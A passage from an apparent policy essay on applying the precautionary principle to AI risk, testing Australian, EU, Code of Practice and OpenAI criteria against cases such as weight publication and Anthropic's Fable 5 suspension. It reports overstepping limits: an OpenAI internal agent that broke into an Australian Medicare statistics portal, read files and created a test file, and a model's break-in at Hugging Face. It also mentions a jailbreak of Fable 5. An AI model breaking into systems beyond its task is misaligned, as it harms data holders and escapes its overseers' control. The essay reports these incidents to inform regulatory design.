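Other critics argue against precaution by pointing to AI's benefits. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now. He argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits are certain and substantial while experts do not agree that the danger exists. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned in 2019 that precaution would "limit innovation and discourage adoption" and so harm growth, competitiveness and social progress. They objected to barriers based on exaggerated fears, not to all regulation.

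Druzin and colleagues reply that Principle 15 requires only that a measure be cost-effective. This reading of the text is correct, but it does not answer the practical worry, because even the cheapest way to reduce a tiny risk can waste money.

Precaution allows a government to act without knowing the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but the value of a rule still depends on that probability. If the chance is one in a thousand and a rule lowers it by a tenth, the rule saves 800,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people, which could justify a considerable loss of economic growth. If the chance is one in a billion, the same rule saves less than one life on average. Supporters and opponents of the rule may therefore agree about how much lives and growth matter and still disagree about the rule, because they estimate the probability differently.

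McGinnis's advice to wait assumes that better knowledge will arrive before the harm. This is often sensible, since most technologies fail in small ways first. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this kind. But the central fear behind the argument for regulation is that people may get only one chance with a system they cannot control, in which case the decisive evidence would come too late. Waiting is easier to defend if regulators decide in advance what evidence would make them act.

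The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects more to the form of regulation. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that generative models such as ChatGPT work differently from the older "big data" systems that regulators designed their risk frameworks for. It recommends regulating specific applications rather than the technology as a whole, and repeats the concern that precaution can distort priorities and serve protectionism.

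Rules for specific applications suit many ordinary harms. A hospital regulator, for example, is better placed than an AI office to judge a tool that reads X-rays. But such rules work badly for dangers that appear before a model has any application. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test, no rule about medical or financial software would have covered it. AEI's proposal is therefore a reason to keep general rules narrow, but not to do without them.

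### Observation and fast response

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who blogs as "prof serious" accepts codes, standards and even criminal penalties where a failure has a credible technical basis, but opposes committing early to restrictions that rest on conjecture about what a technology might do. One of the engineer's worries is that restrictions justified by uncertainty prevent the experiments that would reduce it, and the remaining uncertainty then justifies keeping the restrictions.

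This is a serious objection to a ban on research or on building new models. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to test, because tests, like the surveys the court ordered at Brown Mountain, produce the missing information.

prof serious also fears that regulatory mistakes will last. Developers may build a restriction into the design of their systems, and legislators can repeal a rule more easily than engineers can rebuild everything that depends on it. Established companies may welcome restrictions that keep out new competitors. This is Sunstein's point about irreversibility on both sides, applied to technology. Regular review, which the European Commission's guidelines already require, helps with the legal part of the problem. It does less for investments and designs that companies have abandoned in the meantime. Even so, a poor design choice is usually something people can replace at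 a cost, while extinction is not.

Instead of early restrictions, the essay proposes an observatory with access to data and to reports of incidents and near misses, and with enough technical expertise to interpret them. It would have direct contact with authorities that could quickly require changes to a system or restrict its use. Evidence from tests and near misses should allow these authorities to act before people are harmed.

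An authority that restricts a model after a near miss is acting before anyone has proved that the model will hurt people, which is closer to precaution than the essay's criticism of "speculative harms" suggests. The observatory would also depend on regulation, because companies do not always volunteer data or report failures. Druzin and colleagues could accept the observatory as one way for a state to carry out its duty.

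The remaining disagreement is about harms that happen too fast for a response to contain them. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, an observatory can notice the pattern and have the company correct it, and a delay of a few weeks may be tolerable. But if a company publishes the weights of a model that turns out to be good at designing viruses, the authorities can't recover the copies even if they respond within an hour. Monitoring can also fail when it is most needed, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

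## Applying the standard to AI risk assessment

A duty to assess AI risks has to specify which risks it covers, how much evidence is enough, and what follows from a finding. Four existing tests lead to different answers: the Australian courts' two conditions, the EU courts' test of precaution, the characteristics of systemic risk in the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI's five criteria.

This section applies these tests to two real cases and two invented ones. The Australian statutes concern the environment, so their test applies only by analogy.

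### Publishing the weights of a dangerous model

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model, and its tests show that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known pathogen. This is roughly what OpenAI calls "High" biological capability. An attack could kill thousands of people, so the damage would be serious and irreversible. The test results make the threat plausible, but nobody knows how likely it is that someone will try and succeed. The case meets both Australian conditions, so the company would have to show that the threat is negligible. An EU authority would have evidence of a specific risk. The case also meets OpenAI's five criteria, and the Code includes biological weapons among the dangers that every signatory must assess.

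Most of these results would be the same if the company kept the model on its own servers. The Code addresses the release itself more directly. Samwald and colleagues list a company's release strategy and the ease of removing a model's safeguards among the sources of systemic risk. The safeguards must also suit how the company distributes the model. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens works on the company's servers, but people who run their own copies can leave it out.

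Publishing one model can also weaken the protection of others. Under the Code, a company doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already available for download. This makes sense for each model separately, because a thief would gain little. But a single release can end the duty to protect many weaker models, and withdrawing the release can't reverse that.

The company might argue that similar weights are already public, but this does not help under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which ignores what other advanced models can do. The argument is stronger under the Australian test, because one more release may add little to the threat. However, Preston counted the combined effect of many small decisions. A model that looks similar on a general test may also be much more helpful to a beginner in a laboratory, so the company would need to compare its model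 with the public one on that kind of task.

### A hosted model that the company can withdraw

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

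Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company's understanding was that the government acted because it believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known software flaws. The company found that other public models could discover the same flaws without a jailbreak.

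On this account, the evidence would probably fail both the Australian and EU tests, because it shows neither a threat of serious damage nor a risk specific to Fable 5. But the account comes from the company that had to withdraw its products, and officials may have had better evidence they did not share. Anthropic also thought someone would likely find a "universal" jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities, so the threat was not far-fetched, even if this demonstration was weak evidence for it.

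The Code requires signatories to assess the risk of cyberattacks regardless of how easily they can withdraw the model. OpenAI's criteria apply to kinds of capability, so they do not distinguish a hosted model from a published one either. Preston's list of factors can account for the difference, because it includes whether there are available and acceptable means of managing a threat. Withdrawal was clearly available to Anthropic, but it is harder to say whether it was acceptable, since the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

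Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that restoring the models returned the market to where it had been before the government intervened, which is true of the models' availability. Withdrawing a model can stop further harm from its misuse, but it does not undo harm that has already happened. If a hacker had used Fable 5 to steal a manufacturer's designs on 11 June, switching the model off on 12 June would not have recovered them.

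### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent to look into spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, deleted data or kept its access.

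Disclosure is irreversible in the sense that nobody can make a reader forget what he has read. How much this matters depends on the information. The loss from a leaked diagnosis may last for the rest of a patient's life, but the agency can make a leaked password worthless by changing it. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information taken from the Medicare portal has since been made public. There is therefore no longer a secret to restore.

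A literal reading of "serious or irreversible" might cover even this disclosure, just as it covers felling one old oak. The disclosure would almost certainly not meet the standard under Preston's list of factors, because its known effects were small. Little uncertainty also remains about what the agent did.

Precaution is better applied to preventing the next breach. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications of the June breach "minor" but warned that they could be more serious elsewhere, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An agent with the same abilities could do serious and lasting damage in a database of patient records, and the June breach makes that threat plausible. The threat would probably satisfy the Australian conditions, and an EU authority could cite the breach as evidence of a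 specific risk.

The breach was far too small to meet OpenAI's severity criterion. But OpenAI already tracks cybersecurity, so the incident could still count as evidence of what the agent's model can do.

The Code has a useful category for such events, the "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can oblige a company to update its assessment of a model. If the Medicare breach instead counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day reporting limit would apply. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, four weeks later. The limit would have shortened those four weeks, but not the nearly eight weeks before 12 August, because the five days start only when the company finds out.

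### A hiring tool that is biased for three years

Suppose a chain of shops uses a program to rank job applicants, and for three years the program ranks people over fifty too low. About 900 people miss out on jobs as a result. The chain can correct the program within a week and pay compensation, but it cannot give a 62-year-old back three years of her career. Many of the 900 will never learn why they were rejected, so they won't claim it.

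The harm is arguably serious when added up, and partly irreversible. The harder question under the Australian test is whether there is enough uncertainty. There may be considerable uncertainty about whether the program is biased before anyone checks it, but an audit could settle this in a month at a modest cost, and Preston would then leave the matter to ordinary preventive measures. This is sensible, because discrimination law can deal with proven bias without the precautionary principle. The test's weakness is that somebody first needs a plausible reason to suspect the program, and rejected applicants rarely see how it ranked anyone else.

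An EU authority could act more easily under the general test of precaution. If a sample of 500 applications showed an unexplained gap between age groups, the authority could order a fuller audit without first deciding whether the harm was serious or irreversible.

The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build with them, so the Code does not cover the hiring tool. The provider of the underlying model must consider discrimination when listing possible risks, but much simpler software can be biased in the same way, so the risk would probably not be specific to the most advanced models. The AI Act instead treats hiring tools as high-risk systems, under rules that apply from December 2027. The tool also does not meet OpenAI's criteria, because the harm is not severe enough and the chain can stop it by correcting the program.

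### Where the results differ

| Case | Australian test | EU test of precaution | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a biologically dangerous model | Met | Met | Named danger; must assess | Met |
| Hosted model (Fable 5) | Not shown on the public evidence | Not shown on the public evidence | Named danger; must assess | Met for cyberattacks as a category |
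| Medicare breach itself | Met only on a literal reading | Little left to prevent | Near miss, or arguably a serious breach | Not met |
| A similar breach of patient records | Probably met | Probably met | Named danger if on a large scale | Not met unless the harm is enormous |
| Biased hiring tool | Arguably met until an audit settles the facts | Met if a sample shows a gap | Not covered | Not met |

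The tests give similar results for the possible catastrophe and differ most on harms of moderate size. OpenAI and the Code specify the main dangers in advance, so a company has to test for them even if nobody has complained about a particular model. The Australian and EU tests can cover a wider range of harms, but someone has to produce evidence in each case. A duty to assess could combine the two approaches, with compulsory testing for a short list of dangers and a general rule for the rest.

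### When a delay is worth its cost

Meeting a test does not settle how much precaution is proportionate. The following example uses invented figures. A company has a new model ready for release. Three more months of testing would cost $200 million, the feared harm would cost $50 billion, and the testing would avert half of the risk. If the probability of the harm without the extra testing is *p*, the testing saves *p* × 0.5 × $50 billion on average. The delay pays if this is more than $200 million:

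*p* > 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 50) = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

A regulator who uses this formula doesn't need an exact probability. She only has to judge whether it is above or below 0.8 per cent, although that may be difficult enough. The break-even probability changes considerably with the other figures:

| Change to the example | Delay pays if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| The delay costs $1 billion | 4% |
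| Testing averts only a tenth of the risk | 4% |
| The feared loss is $5 billion | 8% |
| The feared loss is $500 billion | 0.08% |

Irreversibility affects the size of the loss. If the company hosts the model, suppose it can switch it off after the first attack and limit the loss to $5 billion. If it publishes the weights, it cannot stop further attacks, and the loss reaches $50 billion. With a 2 per cent chance of harm, the expected loss is $100 million for a hosted release and $1 billion for publication, so the delay is worth its cost only before publication.

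A delay that passes this test may still be too long. Suppose two weeks of testing would cost $30 million and avert a quarter of the risk. If the probability of harm is 1 per cent, the two weeks save $125 million on average, a net gain of $95 million. Three months of testing saves $250 million on average, but the net gain is only $50 million because the extra testing costs $170 million and saves $125 million. This is why Preston required decision-makers to consider the cost of each increase in precaution.

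The example also shows how large an error can result from assuming that the damage will happen, as Peel objects to doing. That assumption sets *p* at 100 per cent, so any delay costing less than $25 billion would appear worthwhile. Decision-makers could still weigh other interests against the assumed damage, but they would start from a greatly inflated estimate of the expected damage.

The calculation leaves out several things, some of which favor testing and some of which favor releasing the model sooner. The company pays for the delay, while strangers bear most of the loss, so a company that considers only its own costs will test too little. If the loss consists mainly of deaths, someone has to put a price on them. A single figure of $50 billion may also hide a small chance of something far worse. But the $200 million may not include the harm to users who have to wait, such as patients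 who would have benefited from the model's medical research. If a rival is about to release a similar model, testing this one will avert much less than half of the risk.

The calculation also leaves out the value of keeping options open. A company that waits can still publish the weights in three months, perhaps with better evidence, but one that publishes now can't withdraw them. This favours some delay even when the expected costs and savings are about equal. The most serious limitation is that nobody may have good grounds for choosing between a probability of 0.1 per cent and one of 5 per cent. In that case the formula shows where the two sides disagree but does not settle the disagreement.

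### How AI differs from environmental cases

AI models change much faster than most things environmental courts have dealt with. A good survey of frogs may be useful for several years, but an assessment of a model can be out of date within months. Under the Code, companies generally have to update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if a model gains new tools or abilities. Tech Policy Press makes a similar point about laws that apply above a computing-power threshold. Further training can change what a model can do without taking it over that threshold, so regulators need other evidence and the power to update their criteria.

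Fast change can also make a short delay more valuable than it would have been at Brown Mountain, where putting off logging for a few weeks would have done little for the owls. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a few weeks of limited access may let defenders repair the flaws before criminals can use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos to a select group before it released Fable, a version with more safeguards for general use.

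Most of the evidence about AI is private. Outsiders could not search OpenAI's records for the Medicare breach the way the conservation group at Brown Mountain could search the forest for animals. Even OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security, who thought the most important lesson was how long both OpenAI and the Australian government took to detect the breach. A company can hold the evidence without knowing it, so a duty to assess should include a duty to search the company's own records.

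In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) observes that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right points. Genes from modified crops can also spread beyond recall, but pollen spreads them season by season, while people around the world can download model weights within hours.

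Publishing a model's weights is in one respect easier to regulate than damage to the climate, because it is a deliberate act by an identifiable company, and a regulator can require an assessment first. Theft of the weights is harder to deal with, because the thief decides when it happens.

### Defining reversal and seriousness

A law that gives irreversibility any role should define it by how long reversal would take, how much it would cost, and what loss would remain, such as the owls' missing nesting hollows in a regrown forest. A definition for AI might treat harm as irreversible unless the people affected can regain an equivalent position within two years, at a cost that someone can reasonably be expected to pay, and with no more than a minor loss remaining. Under this definition, the Medicare disclosure would count as reversible, as far as anyone knows, but a leak of patients' diagnoses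 would be irreversible, as would the loss of years for some of the rejected job applicants.

This definition creates arbitrary boundaries, since a power shortage that lasts 23 months is hardly different from one that lasts 25. Two years may also be far too long for a hospital without electricity and too short for a damaged career, so the law might need several periods. But lawyers would at least be arguing about how long recovery will take, which engineers and doctors can help estimate.

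Serious harm should be enough to require an assessment, even if it is reversible. The Supreme Court of Victoria interpreted the Australian principle this way in the drinking-water case that Mondaq reported. Requiring irreversibility as well can exclude cases like the eighteen-month power shortage, which might fall outside the AI Act's two-day deadline. Irreversible harm should also be enough if it is more than trivial, a condition that would exclude cases such as one old oak or a harmless test file that an agent had left on a server.

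This wider trigger would require companies to assess more risks, which could leave fewer experts for the worst ones. Regulators can reduce this extra work by asking for less detail about smaller risks. The Code already does this and also lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

### Evidence and proof

The law should require less evidence to start an investigation than to justify a restriction. In *Telstra* and *Pfizer*, the courts had good reasons not to let speculation justify restricting a product. But applying the same standard to investigations would block investigation of hazards that nobody has looked for, like the possible threat to the kite at Brown Mountain. The precautionary principle can also affect what an assessment has to cover. In *Gray v Minister for Planning and Others* (2006), the New South Wales Land and Environment Court applied the principle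 to the environmental assessment of a new coal mine, including the mine's effects on the climate.

A credible account of how an AI model could cause serious harm should be enough to require tests. A restriction should require stronger evidence, such as test results, an incident or a near miss. Companies should also run a basic set of tests on every advanced model, even if nobody suspects a problem. Many of these tests will find nothing, and a fixed set can miss a danger nobody has thought of, so the Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

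The burden of proof should depend on who has the evidence. A regulator could first have to produce evidence of a plausible risk, as the European Commission had to do for neonicotinoids. The company would then have to prove what it can know, including which tests it ran, what the results were and whether its safeguards work. It should not have to prove that the model can never cause serious harm, because no developer could do so.

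A company that supplies the evidence can choose tests that make its model look safe. The Code limits this by requiring reports to include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Independent evaluators also generally get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the company normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Information Age reports that Australia's government plans to go further, with a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models.

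These requirements are hardest on small developers, which have fewer staff to run tests and write reports. In the United States, a rule that made companies justify publishing weights might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. American courts usually make the government justify blocking speech before it is published. If they treated weights as speech, the burden of justification might have to stay with the government.

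### Written reasons and review dates

A regulator that restricts a model should give its reasons in writing so that judges can catch failures like the missing impact assessment in the fipronil case. The June directive against Anthropic would have been much harder to review. According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail, and the government gave its evidence only verbally. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

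The same problem affects the American system that followed. The administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. Without published criteria, a company cannot tell whether officials are treating it the same way as its rivals.

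Companies should also give written reasons. The Code requires them to provide a justification that describes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This is especially useful because the company must state before release what would change its assessment.

Writing reasons takes time, and publishing them can be dangerous if they describe a working jailbreak. The regulator could give the full reasons to the company and a court immediately and publish a summary once the company has fixed the problem. In an emergency, it could issue a short statement first and the full reasons within a week.

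Restrictions should also be provisional, like the tribunal's order in the tuna case, and have a date for review. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, and before they ended the government had let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. A regulator that expects to learn more should plan from the start to restore access gradually.

Reviews take up experts' time, and companies find it hard to plan when a restriction might end in three months. The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses the review date. If the restriction then lapses, a dangerous model could be released because the regulator has a backlog. If it continues indefinitely, the regulator has little reason to hurry. One compromise is to extend the restriction once, for a month, after which it lapses unless the regulator renews it with new reasons.

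The regulator can reverse a mistaken ban on publishing the weights at the review, but it can't undo a mistaken permission, because copies will still exist. The company could therefore offer the model only through its own servers for the first six months, so that the regulator could look at how people had used it before deciding about the weights. Researchers who need the weights to study the model and small companies that want to run it on their own computers would have to wait.
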